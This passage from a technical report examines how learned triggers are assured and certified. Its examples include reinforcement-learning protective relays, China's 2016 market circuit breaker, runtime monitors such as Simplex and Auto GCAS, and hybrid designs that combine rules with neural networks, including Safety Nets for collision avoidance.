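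The team tested the policy on 214 new episodes with a fault and 11 with a harmless event, such as switching. They counted only the first trip in each episode, because a real relay cannot undo a trip. The table shows four of the ten versions they trained.

| Version | Correct line (of 214) | Wrong line | Missed | False trips (of 11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 210 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Stronger conservative term | 197 | 15 | 2 | 6 |
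| Weaker conservative term | 200 | 1 | 13 | 4 |
| More weight on later rewards | 211 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

The default version found the right line in 98 percent of faults but tripped a healthy line in 73 percent of the harmless events. It tripped at only about 2 percent of the moments when it should have waited, but those errors all fell within the 11 harmless events, and a single error is enough to cut off a line. The version with the best moment-by-moment F1 score tripped the wrong line 15 times, so developers who selected a policy by that score would have chosen a worse relay.

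The designers set the penalty for a false trip at 100 points and the reward for a correct one at 5. When they changed the penalty to 10 or 200, the policy's decisions stayed the same. The training data contained no examples of a trip before a fault or during a harmless event, so the program never applied the penalty. A reviewer who read only the design documents would have concluded that the policy had learned to avoid false trips.

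The trial included only 11 harmless events, so the default version's true false-trip rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43 to 90 percent. Even if a policy had no false trips in those events, the result would support only a rate below about 24 percent. The team trained each version once, on one grid, and did not include a conventional relay for comparison.

The recorded simulations also do not respond to the policy's actions, so the trial leaves out how a trip affects other lines. Wu and colleagues' simulator does respond, but neither trial can show whether real faults resemble the simulated ones. Oelhaf and colleagues therefore claim that their approach is feasible, but not that it is ready for use. They recommend testing frozen policies on real controller hardware connected to a simulator, with many more harmless events, and adding supervisory logic.

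### What relay practice would lose

The formula for an overcurrent relay lets engineers calculate how long one relay will wait for another. On feeders that branch outward from a substation, Wu's team replaces this calculation with a training order. They train the relay farthest from the substation first and freeze its policy. The next relay then learns to act as its backup, and so on towards the substation. *Nested Reinforcement Learning Based Control for Protective Relays in Power Distribution Systems* (2019), an earlier paper on the method, counts a backup relay tripping before the primary relay as a false operation. It reports a failure rate in backup situations of zero for the learned relay and 9.6 percent for the conventional strategy.

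But each relay has learned to work with its neighbour's behaviour, with no agreed delay that the neighbour must keep to. If a utility replaces or retrains one relay, it may have to retrain every relay between that one and the substation. With conventional relays, an engineer can recalculate the delays and change a setting.

Commissioning tests would also lose some of their value. Before a conventional relay enters service, a technician can feed it a known current and compare the trip time with the relay's specified curve. With a learned relay, the technician could compare its output with that of the developers' copy of the neural network. This would reveal a damaged file or a faulty processor, but not a bad trip condition, because the copy would have the same fault.

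When a relay operates wrongly, engineers look for the cause so they can correct it on other lines too. With a learned relay, they would face the same difficulty as investigators replaying the Tornado's flight through a network.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid that assume all of these practices. PRC-027 requires owners to coordinate relay settings, PRC-005 requires them to maintain and test relays on a schedule, and PRC-004 requires them to identify misoperations and address the causes. Hu and colleagues tell developers to prepare for future compliance tests under NERC's standards. A technician could check that a learned relay contains the approved file of weights, much as technicians now check settings, but finding and correcting the cause of a misoperation would be much harder. The standards mostly do not apply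 to local distribution grids, so a utility would face fewer formal obstacles to trying a learned relay there.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

Publishing the threshold for a market halt may affect share prices, because investors can read it and act before the halt, whereas publishing a relay's pickup setting does not affect the current in a power line. Market halts are therefore a useful test of whether making a trigger transparent has drawbacks.

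China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in early January 2016. According to BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, a 5 percent move in the CSI 300 share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move stopped it for the rest of the day. The breaker halted trading on two of its first four days. On the second, 7 January, the market closed after being open for less than half an hour. The index's move had reached 7 percent one minute after trading resumed from the first halt, as DW's *China shares trade suspended* reported.

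The regulator suspended the breaker that evening. In Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), the regulator's spokesman, Deng Ge, says the breaker was not the main reason for the slump, but its "negative effect" had outweighed the positive one. Analysts told Fortune that the two thresholds were too low and too close together. After the first halt, a further fall of only two percentage points would leave investors unable to sell until the next day. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices.

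### Whether a known threshold attracts prices

Researchers call the suspected cause the magnet effect. The leading study, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), models a market with and without a breaker. Investors cannot sell during a halt, even if bad news arrives, so as the price nears the threshold they become less willing to hold shares through a halt, and some sell early. The price then has to fall further to attract buyers, which brings it even closer to the threshold. In the model, prices become much more volatile near the threshold and a halt becomes more likely.

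Halts are too rare for a direct statistical test. *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey's article about research by Chen and colleagues, reports that the US breaker stopped trading only once between 1988 and the start of 2020, then four times in ten days that March. Chen and colleagues therefore used trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 to measure how far the market was from the next threshold at each moment. As the market neared the threshold, volatility and trading increased and large downward moves became more likely. Volatility rose most steeply close to the threshold.

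These findings match Chen and colleagues' model but are not conclusive. The market is close to the threshold only after a large fall, when investors have other reasons to be nervous, and it is hard to separate those reasons from the effect of the threshold. In the model, the overall effect of circuit breakers on investors can be negative or positive.

Exchanges interpret March 2020 very differently. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, the opposite of what a magnet effect would predict, and that prices stabilised afterwards. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), from a group the US exchanges formed with advisers from trading firms, similarly concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Both bodies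 represent organisations that run the mechanism, but their data still deserve weight.

March 2020 is also a limited test of whether selling builds up as the threshold approaches, because three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after a single second, leaving little time for regular trading. The 18 March halt was the only one that followed a gradual fall of 7 percent during the day. Chen told Vereckey that there were no obvious signs of dysfunction before the March halts and that the market would probably have been fine without them.

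Evidence from other markets is no more decisive. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) found inconsistent results. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that, on one measure, the pull of individual shares' price ceilings grew sixfold as the index came within 3 percent of the market-wide threshold. But this finding comes from a small group of shares that reached their ceilings while the market was collapsing. A magnet effect is plausible, and probably stronger when the threshold lies within the market's normal range of movement, as it did in China. Its size under the wider American thresholds is uncertain.

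Chen recommends setting thresholds according to a market's normal volatility and looking for direct signs of disorderly trading instead of relying on price alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* calculates that triggering halts at a set level of volatility instead of a set price would reduce the magnet effect. This result is theoretical and does not come from a trial on an exchange.

A learned trigger might also weaken the magnet effect, because investors could not easily calculate how close the market was to a halt. But an exchange could get the same benefit by keeping a simple rule secret, and if it published a network's weights, trading firms could run the network themselves and estimate the distance. The harm in China came from what investors knew about the threshold, whereas certification requires only that the regulator and its reviewers can read the rule. Reviewers could read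 Patriot's missile criteria, for example, even though the criteria were not public. Keeping a market-halt rule secret, however, would prevent outsiders from checking it for mistakes or confirming that the exchange had applied it fairly.

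## Runtime monitors and the problem of a safe fallback

Oelhaf and colleagues recommended adding supervisory logic to their learned relay. One form of supervisory logic is a runtime monitor, a separate component that watches a system in operation and blocks or replaces its action when a condition is met. If engineers can certify the monitor and the replacement action by established methods, they may not have to certify the learned policy to the same level.

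### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. An unverified controller normally runs the system, and a switch hands control to a simpler, verified fallback before the system reaches a state in which the fallback could no longer keep it safe. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) presents Simplex as a general way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's summary of Sha's paper, identifies a simple, dependable core for the critical functions as the key to reliability, more important than the degree of diversity among components.

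Sorting a list is an easy case for a runtime monitor. A computer can let an untrusted program sort the list, check that the items are in order and none is missing, and run a slow but proven program if the check fails. Checking the result is much easier than sorting the list, and a bad result does no harm before the check. A vehicle is harder to protect, because by the time a bad action has visible effects, a fallback may be unable to undo them.

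Engineers therefore need to know the recoverable set, which contains every state from which the fallback can still prevent harm. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this set from the larger set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A car heading towards a wall at 20 metres per second from one metre away has not crashed yet, but it can no longer brake in time.

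Suppose that a vehicle approaches an obstacle at v = 20 metres per second, and that the fallback brakes at b = 5 metres per second squared. It needs v²/2b, or 40 metres, to stop. But the monitor checks only every 0.1 seconds (Δ), and until the next check the learned controller may accelerate at a = 2 metres per second squared. If d is the distance to the obstacle, the monitor must switch when

d < vΔ + aΔ²/2 + (v + aΔ)²/2b

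In the worst case, the vehicle travels 2.0 metres before the next check and reaches 20.2 metres per second, from which it needs another 40.8 metres to stop. The monitor can therefore leave the learned controller in charge for another tenth of a second only if at least 42.8 metres or so remain. Below that distance it must switch to the fallback, even though the controller may have been about to brake anyway.

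| Time between checks | Assumed braking | Switching distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 5 m/s² | 42.8 m |
| 1 s | 5 m/s² | 69.4 m |
| 0.1 s | 4 m/s² | 53.0 m |

An assessor can trace this formula to a requirement, test the code on both sides of the boundary and prove that it works for every speed in the operating domain. The assessor must also accept the brakes, the sensor that measures speed and distance, and the assumed limits on braking and acceleration. On a wet road where braking reaches only 4 metres per second squared, a vehicle that switches at 42.8 metres hits the obstacle at 7.6 metres per second. Designing for wet roads avoids this collision but causes more needless switches on dry ones.

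The learned controller's weights do not appear in the formula, so its developers can retrain it without invalidating the proof, as long as something other than the controller, such as the engine's power, limits the acceleration. This preserves much of the assurance that would otherwise be lost with retraining.

Some monitors, called filters, adjust the proposed action instead of replacing it. At 42.5 metres, a Simplex switch would brake fully, but a filter could just forbid acceleration, because a vehicle that holds its speed until the next check needs only 42.0 metres to stop. Filters intervene more gently but usually require more computation. When the policy uses reinforcement learning, researchers often call the monitor a shield, and it may block dangerous actions during training as well as in service.

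For complicated systems, engineers may be unable to write a formula for the recoverable set. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback at each check to test whether it reaches a known safe state. For a car, that might be a standstill. An aeroplane cannot stop in flight, so its safe state might be a circle it can keep flying.

### Automatic recovery on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has flown on US Air Force F-16s since 2014. It works like a runtime monitor for a learned policy, but protects against a human pilot's errors instead. According to Air Combat Command, the system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is likely, it warns the pilot, and if the pilot does not respond, it rolls the aircraft upright and climbs at 5 g. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and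 Auto GCAS ended the resulting dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with 12 saves and 13 surviving pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved. It also reports that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground causes 75 percent of F-16 fatalities, and that the system can prevent 98 percent of these. The counts of saves are strong evidence that the recovery works, but they don't measure how often the system pulled up needlessly or too late.

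Its designers took needless recoveries seriously. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists their priorities in order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Putting collisions last makes sense because the system protects only pilots who leave it on, and one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off.

Researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, to decide when a recovery would be a nuisance. The researchers measured how much longer each pilot could have waited before the recovery would just scrape the ground. From the results, they decided that a recovery starting with less than 1.5 seconds left does not count as a nuisance. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that engineers later adjusted the path predictions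 and altitude buffers to extend the protection and reduce nuisances further.

Auto GCAS is not allowed to start a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a supporting system has failed. In these states, the fallback is itself unsafe or unwanted. There are few such states because climbing is nearly always safe for an aircraft that is about to hit the ground.

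### Learned agents in a fighter

The US Air Force tests flight-control software on the X-62A, a modified F-16. Learned agents flew it in 12 tests in December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. ADBR, an Australian defence magazine, reports that the team found some differences from the simulations and that a safety pilot was on board. Within a year the agents were flying mock dogfights against crewed F-16s. Edwards Air Force Base says that there were 21 test flights, that over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software were changed, and that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

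The team left the aircraft's "safety trips" unchanged throughout. According to The Air Current, these date from the late 1990s and monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the test school's chief test pilot, said every flight had been rated "low risk", meaning no more dangerous than ordinary flying in an F-16. In later tests, learned agents used infrared sensor data to intercept a crewed T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*).

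Under the zero-failure calculation, 21 flights without an accident support only the claim that the accident rate is below about 13 percent per flight. The case for safety therefore rests on the trips and their long record, which is why the team could keep rewriting the other software. It also rests on a pilot who can take over and land, whereas few automatic triggers could hand a decision to a person in time.

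### Needless stops and optimistic models

A monitor that stops a vehicle too readily can make it useless. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a driving simulator. Its monitor uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and a simple geometric method guaranteed to detect obstacles above a certain height at a given distance. If the learned driver misses such an obstacle, the monitor brakes.

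The researchers made the learned driver ignore a stationary obstacle and ran each set-up ten times. When the obstacle was in the vehicle's lane, the driver hit it in all ten runs without the monitor and in none with it. They then moved the obstacle to the neighbouring lane, where it posed no danger. The unmonitored driver finished the route in all ten runs, but the monitor stopped the vehicle in nine of ten. When the monitor also received the learned system's estimate of the lane boundaries, it stopped the vehicle needlessly in three of ten runs. With so few runs, the true rate of needless stops in this last set-up could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent.

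Using lane data makes the monitor less independent. Bansal and colleagues prove that it still protects against missed obstacles when the lane estimate is correct, and point out that a driver with wrong lane data is unsafe anyway. They also calculate the probability of failure when the obstacle and lane estimates are both wrong, assuming that each fault has an even chance of spreading to any component that depends on it. The probability is 75 percent with no monitor, 62.5 percent with a monitor that uses lane data, and 50 percent with the original monitor. Both estimates come from the same network and sensors, so one confusing scene could make both wrong.

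A trial with a wheeled delivery robot exposed a different weakness. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, required the robot to stay within 1 metre of its path. They calculated in advance the set of states from which simple steering controllers could bring it back. Every 0.05 seconds, the monitor predicted the robot's next state and switched to one of these controllers if that state was outside this set.

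In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, the team reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds. The simulated robot never strayed more than 0.98 metres. They then injected similar faults into the physical robot and varied how far ahead the monitor looked.

| Look-ahead | Interventions | Exceeded 1 metre | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
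| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The equations left out the real robot's wheel slip and motor delay. Looking further ahead compensated for this, but the team found the necessary 0.75 seconds by trial rather than deriving it. The guarantee on the physical robot is therefore statistical. Observing no violations in 70 interventions supports a violation rate below about 4 percent per intervention, under the conditions of the test.

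Jäger and colleagues also let a neural network trained to imitate a person drive the robot along an urban track. With a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the monitor intervened about once in each of three runs, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the robot stayed within about 0.41 metres of its path. Needless switches seem to have been rare, although in the earlier tests the monitor switched once, for a single control period, because the navigation software had redrawn the path.

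A monitor must also finish each check in time. The robot's monitor took at most 4.13 of the 50 milliseconds available. The time limit matters more for heavier calculations, such as the one in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025). The monitor in that paper checks a neural network that is supposed to mark the boundary of a safe region. It verifies the network only for states that the system could reach soon, rather than for every possible state.

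The method is sound if each check covers the time the fail-safe action takes plus two sampling intervals, and finishes within one interval. For the braking vehicle, which takes 4 seconds to stop, each check would have to cover 4.2 seconds and finish within 0.1 seconds. The saving can be very large, but Henzinger and colleagues' monitor only raises the alarm, so engineers still have to supply the fail-safe action.

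### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

The monitors described so far compare physical quantities with limits derived from physics. Another kind compares inputs with the training data and flags any that are unlike it. In the miniature relay network's case, if no training example with a current below the pickup lasted longer than two seconds, such a monitor could flag healthy load at half the pickup after two seconds, before the retrained network trips falsely at 3.06 seconds.

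The network may handle an unfamiliar input correctly and make a mistake on a familiar one. Unlike a physical limit, beyond which a vehicle may be unable to stop, a measure of unfamiliarity is not tied directly to harm.

Even a good monitor of this kind can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose it flags 95 percent of unfamiliar inputs and only 1 percent of familiar ones, and one input in 10,000 is unfamiliar. In a million inputs, it correctly flags 95, misses five, and wrongly flags 9,999, so over 99 percent of its alarms are false. Testers can measure the false-alarm rate on ordinary data, but a measured miss rate applies only to the kinds of unfamiliar input they thought to collect.

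Physical monitors still have this problem if a learned system supplies their measurements. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still recommends Simplex for operation, but warns that uncertainty in perception carries over into the scene description that later components use. It calls for components to report "unknown" when their assumptions fail.

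Some systems can choose a safe action even when all they have is "unknown". Crenshaw worked on a laboratory test track where model cars sometimes collided because a camera system misjudged their positions. The improved system reported the positions correctly at least 99 percent of the time, along with a measure of confidence. It stopped any car whose position was too uncertain, which works as a fallback because a stationary model car is safe wherever it is.

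### When neither action is safe

Simplex needs an action that is safe in the current state. Bansal and colleagues assume in their proof that the vehicle starts in a state from which the monitor can always find a safe action, and that this action leads to another such state. An air-defence battery may have no safe action.

| | Object is a friendly aircraft | Object is a missile |
|---|---|---|
| Battery fires | May kill the crew | Probably stops the missile |
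| Battery holds fire | No harm | Missile may hit its target |

If the radar data are consistent with both columns, neither row is safe. A relay has the same problem, because tripping a healthy line may black out a hospital, and staying closed may let a fallen wire start a fire. Calling one action the fallback does not make it safe. Holding fire, as the batteries did in 2003 while their launchers were on standby, protects aircraft but not the people the battery is supposed to defend.

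The designers could choose whichever action does less expected harm. If shooting down a friendly aircraft is nine times as bad as letting a missile through, the battery should fire only when the probability that the object is a missile exceeds 90 percent. But the monitor would have to estimate that probability, which is already the trigger's job. If it uses the same data and similar logic, it will probably repeat the trigger's mistakes. If its estimate is more reliable, the designers should ask why they are not using that estimate to make the decision. Hobbs and colleagues similarly advise against a runtime monitor where a simple controller could meet the requirements by itself.

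Sorting was easy to protect because checking an answer takes less knowledge than finding it. Similarly, a vehicle's monitor only has to check whether the brakes can still stop the vehicle in time, not work out the best route. A monitor for a weapon that must distinguish friend from enemy lacks this advantage, because checking the decision to fire takes the same knowledge as making it.

The problem is less severe when waiting is safe for a while. If a missile will arrive in 60 seconds and an interceptor needs 15 to reach it, the battery can spend up to 45 seconds gathering data. The RAF board thought a delay would probably have saved the Tornado. But waiting only postpones the choice, and at the deadline the battery must act on whatever information it has.

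Other equipment can also make one of the errors tolerable. If a second relay nearer the power station will trip 0.85 seconds later, as in the earlier example, the learned relay can stay closed when it is unclear whether there is a fault. If there is one, it lasts longer and more customers lose power, but the second relay ends it. A market halt is easier to use as a fallback because a needless one ends after 15 minutes, although China's experience shows that it can do harm in that time. An interceptor's hit on an aircraft cannot be reversed.

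### Limits that need no classification

A monitor can enforce limits on where, when and how often a trigger may act without judging every decision or classifying the target. For example, it might forbid launches at anything inside a protected corridor, launches outside a defended area, or more than a set number of launches per minute. The Pentagon's directive already requires autonomous weapons to keep engagements within the time and area a commander intends, and a monitor could enforce this with a clock and a map.

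Such rules restore much of the assurance that a learned policy loses. Anyone with access can read them, an assessor can test them at their limits, and they still hold after developers retrain the network. They also let commanders make some decisions in advance. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors after 2003, and a corridor covering the Tornado's approach would have blocked the launch despite the misclassification.

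The trigger will miss any real threat that meets the exception. An enemy who learns where a corridor is can send a missile along it, so the people who draw the corridor must accept that risk. A similar rule could forbid a learned relay to trip below its pickup. That would prevent the miniature network's false trip on healthy load, but on a feeder with many solar panels it would also block trips on real faults that draw less current than the normal load.

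Rate limits reduce the total harm but don't prevent the first mistake. Oelhaf and colleagues' policy controls 15 line segments, and a monitor that allowed one trip per minute would stop a faulty policy from disconnecting them all at once. The policy could still disconnect the wrong segment, and if two real faults occurred together, a backup would have to clear the second. Similarly, a missile battery limited to one launch per minute could still shoot down an aircraft by mistake with its first launch.

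Geographic limits also depend on correct positions. The X-62A's safety trips mostly concern the aircraft's own flight, which its instruments measure well, but a corridor rule needs the position of another object. If Hawley is right that a false track led to the loss of the F/A-18, a corridor around the real aircraft would not have blocked a launch at a false track outside the corridor. To prevent the shootdown, the rule would have had to forbid any launch that might carry an interceptor near the corridor, which would leave a larger area undefended.

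## Designs that combine rules and learned policies

A runtime monitor lets a learned policy decide and intervenes when necessary. Other hybrid designs let the learned component make only part of the decision. How much assurance an assessor can recover depends on which part that is.

| What the learned component does | What people can still read | What still depends on training |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses among approved relay settings | Every setting and the trip rule | Whether the setting suits the grid at that moment |
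| Decides alongside a rule | The rule and how the two decisions combine | One of the two error rates |
| Reproduces most of a table | The table and a list of corrections | Nothing at the table's grid points |
| Serves as the model for a decision tree | The tree, if it is small | Nothing in service, if the tree replaces the network |
| Supplies an input to a rule | The rule | Whether the input is true |

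### Choosing among approved settings

A relay can store several setting groups, each with its own pickup, time multiplier and curve constants. *A Probabilistic Approach to Adaptive Protection in the Smart Grid* (2023) describes a design in which engineers calculate these groups before installation by simulating many faults. They also fit a statistical classifier to the simulated faults to find which grid changes matter most for the relay. In service, a central controller signals the relay to switch groups only when such a change requires it. The relay times its trip from local measurements and the active group, so no learned component takes part in the trip itself.

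A learned model could also choose which settings group is in service. On the feeder in Wu and colleagues' calculations, it might switch between a pickup of 2 times the load current and, when solar panels supply much of the load, a pickup of 1.5 times. If the model wrongly chooses the higher pickup on a sunny day, the relay can miss a fault, and if it wrongly chooses the lower one, a peak in demand may trip the line. But however badly the model was trained, it cannot make the relay trip below 1.5 times the load current. An assessor can test both groups in the usual way and list what happens when each is active at the wrong time.

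This list can get long. If six neighbouring relays each choose independently among four groups of settings, the delays have to be compatible in all 4,096 combinations. If a single model instead identifies which of four layouts the whole feeder is in, and each layout fixes all the settings, there are only four combinations.

In *Substation-level Circuit Topology Estimation Using Machine Learning*, Ruiz Garcia, Poudel and colleagues built a model of the second kind. Utilities can reroute power by opening and closing breakers between branches of a feeder, and the breakers normally report their positions. When communication with them fails, the model uses measurements from relays that are still reachable to infer which of four layouts is in use. The team simulated a year of operation for each layout in five-minute steps, trained classifiers on the first six months and tested them on the rest.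 With data from three relays, the F1 scores were at least 0.999. The lowest score, 0.987, came from a simple classifier with noisy data from one relay. If that score is close to the share of correct answers, that classifier would misidentify the layout for about 19 minutes a day.

The team measured how well the classifiers recognised the layout, but not whether the relays then tripped correctly. Storm damage that cuts communication might also leave the feeder in a fifth layout, which the model would still have to classify as one of the four.

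In *Prediction of Relay Settings in an Adaptive Protection System* (Summers, Patel and colleagues, 2022), a forecasting algorithm in each relay predicts the pickup and time multiplier directly. The trip formula is as readable as before, but there is no longer a short list of settings to approve. Written limits on the predictions would bound what one relay can do, but they would not ensure that neighbouring relays trip in the right order.

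A design is easiest to assess when a program proposes settings and engineers review them before use. Hu and colleagues describe such a case in Colombia, where a distance relay, which uses voltage and current to estimate how far away a fault is, had failed to trip on a 115-kilovolt line during a blackout. The utility found that it had the wrong length for the line, and used an evolutionary search program to find new settings. The proposed settings scored 50.2 percent on the program's own performance measure, compared with 27.8 percent for conventional settings. But engineers found that the relay's fastest stage would also respond to some faults at the substation beyond the line, so they adopted the settings with a 0.1-second delay on that stage. They could find and fix the flaw because the program had produced a few numbers with known meanings.

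### Requiring both or accepting either

A rule and a learned model can also examine every event together, with the relay tripping either when both indicate a fault (AND) or when at least one does (OR). Suppose the rule misses 1 in 1,000 faults and falsely trips on 1 in 10,000 disturbances, such as motor starts. The model misses 1 in 2,000 faults and falsely trips on 1 in 1,000 disturbances.

If the errors are independent, combining the components with AND gives a miss rate of 1 − (1 − 0.001)(1 − 0.0005), or about 0.0015, because the relay misses a fault if either component does. The false-trip rate is 0.0001 × 0.001, or 0.0000001. Combining them with OR gives a miss rate of 0.0000005 and a false-trip rate of about 0.0011.

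| Design | Misses per million faults | False trips per million disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 1,000 | 100 |
| Model alone | 500 | 1,000 |
| AND, independent errors | 1,500 | 0.1 |
| OR, independent errors | 0.5 | 1,100 |

The very small numbers in the table assume that the rule and the model fail independently. Suppose that both read the same current sensor, and that in 1 of 5,000 faults it distorts the signal so badly that both miss the fault. Even if their individual miss rates stay the same, OR then misses about 200 faults per million, 400 times as many as in the table. If the sensor also makes both trip falsely in 1 of 50,000 disturbances, AND has about 20 false trips per million disturbances instead of 0.1.

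Part of the benefit doesn't depend on the rule and the model failing independently. With AND, the relay can trip only when the rule does, so it has at most 100 false trips per million disturbances, however poor the model is. With OR, the relay trips whenever the rule does, so it misses at most 1,000 faults per million. The assessor can therefore reuse the rule's evidence for one kind of error and needs new evidence about the model only for the other. With AND, the new evidence must show that the model rarely blocks a correct trip. By the zero-failure calculation, about 6,000 representative faults without a miss would support the assumed rate of 1 in 2,000.

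An AND combination, which trips only when the rule and the classifier both indicate a fault, suits a relay that trips too readily. After a nearby short circuit, a generator may swing back and forth relative to the grid, and its relay can trip as if the swing were a fault. *Machine Learning Classifier for Supporting Generator’s Impedance-Based Relay Protection Functions* proposes a classifier that helps block the relay during swings from which the generator will recover. Rezaei and colleagues (2020) added a classifier to a relay that protects the connection to a wind farm. The scoping review by Oelhaf and colleagues lists its accuracy as 97.5 percent, with no false trips during faults elsewhere or changes in wind. But the review lists the number of test cases as unspecified, so readers can't calculate a false-trip rate from the result.

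OR suits a relay that is known to miss certain faults. For example, a wire that falls on ice may draw too little current for any overcurrent relay to detect. Hu and colleagues describe a 1991 project at New York State Electric & Gas in which engineers trained a neural network to recognise such faults, using more than 300 sets of field data, some of them superimposed. Joining such a network to an overcurrent relay by OR would preserve every trip the relay already makes, and any additional false trips would come from the network.

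*Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how far errors coincide. It compared three learned detectors with a conventional measure of imbalance between the three phases on 9,022 simulated faults, with each detector set to give a false indication in about 1 of 1,000 short time windows. The best learned detector missed 0.007 percent of the windows during an established fault, compared with 38.29 percent for the conventional measure.

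Of the physical conditions the team examined, high fault resistance had the most consistent link with misses. For all four detectors, false indications clustered just after a fault had ended, probably because the currents were still settling. At least one occurred after the fault in 11 to 19 percent of the simulated runs. These figures do not show how often two detectors erred in the same window, but they make it hard to believe that the detectors' errors are independent.

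The detectors also had different weaknesses. The conventional measure cannot keep responding to a perfectly balanced three-phase fault, because there is no imbalance to measure, whereas the learned detectors also use voltages and the shape of the signals. A designer who combines detectors with OR should look for detectors that cover each other's weaknesses instead of relying on two low error rates. Testers should also deliberately degrade the signals the detectors share, because Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026) found in *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection* that a model's performance on clean measurements did not determine its performance on degraded ones.

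A weighted vote falls between AND, where every method must agree, and OR, where any one method is enough. The commercial relay that uses a small neural network to detect a lingering arc gives each of its detection methods a weight. If three methods, including the network, each count for one point and the relay needs two, the network can never decide alone, but it can if it counts for two points. An assessor can tell whether the network can decide alone from the voting weights and the threshold, without understanding the network.

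Porawagamage, Dharmapala and colleagues (2024), in *A review of machine learning applications in power system protection*, suggest confining the model to a bounded region of well-understood physical quantities, on top of a simpler rule. With M again as the current divided by the pickup, such a relay might follow this condition:

trip if M > 3, or if M > 1 and the model indicates a fault

The requirement "never trip below the pickup" now traces to one comparison in the code and is still met after any retraining. The same is true of the requirement to trip on every large current. The outcome depends on the model only when the current is between one and three times the pickup.

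Porawagamage and colleagues knew of no manufacturer that had put machine learning into a real-time protective relay, although Hu's working group had described the arc detector as part of a real product the year before. Both statements can be true if the one in the review refers to relays that decide when to trip, because the arc detector only helps decide when to reconnect a line.

### A table that corrects a network

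Collision-avoidance networks imitate a table, so their designers have a complete list of right answers, which relay designers rarely have. In A Safety Net, developers compare the network with the table and store the table's answer wherever the network is wrong. In service, the system looks for a stored correction first and runs the network only if there is none.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, by Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, credits the idea to Damour and colleagues (2021). Damour's team divided the possible encounters into boxes along the table's grid lines. They then tried to prove that the network's advice was consistent with the table everywhere inside each box, not just at the corners. They ran a fast verification tool first, then used slower solvers, including Reluplex, on the boxes it left undecided. Any box without a proof went into the Safety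 Net.

This method covers measurements between grid points, but the team fixed the speeds of both aircraft and considered only encounters with no time left before the loss of vertical separation, which left 304,000 boxes. Their two best networks agreed with the table in 95.4 and 95.8 percent of cases. The networks took up about 122 and 218 megabytes, and the corrections only 162 and 39 kilobytes.

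Christensen and colleagues replaced the proofs with a check of every grid point. They used two simplified, open-source systems related to ACAS X, one for turns and one for climbs and descents.

| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Networks agree with the table | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections needed | About 7,500 | About 814,000 |
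| Size of networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The team trained and tested the networks on the same data. This would normally be a serious mistake, but it is harmless here because the networks only have to memorise the table, and the corrections cover whatever they fail to memorise.

The design recovers a great deal of assurance because developers can check every answer against a table entry. This gives EASA a measured error of zero at the grid points instead of a loose statistical bound. Retraining is no longer a problem, because developers can repeat the comparison and store a new set of corrections. Checking the vertical system takes about 28 minutes at the 46 microseconds per decision that the team measured on a desktop processor. Developers could also repeat the check on the aircraft's own computer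 to find any answers that rounding changes.

### What "100 percent correct" covers

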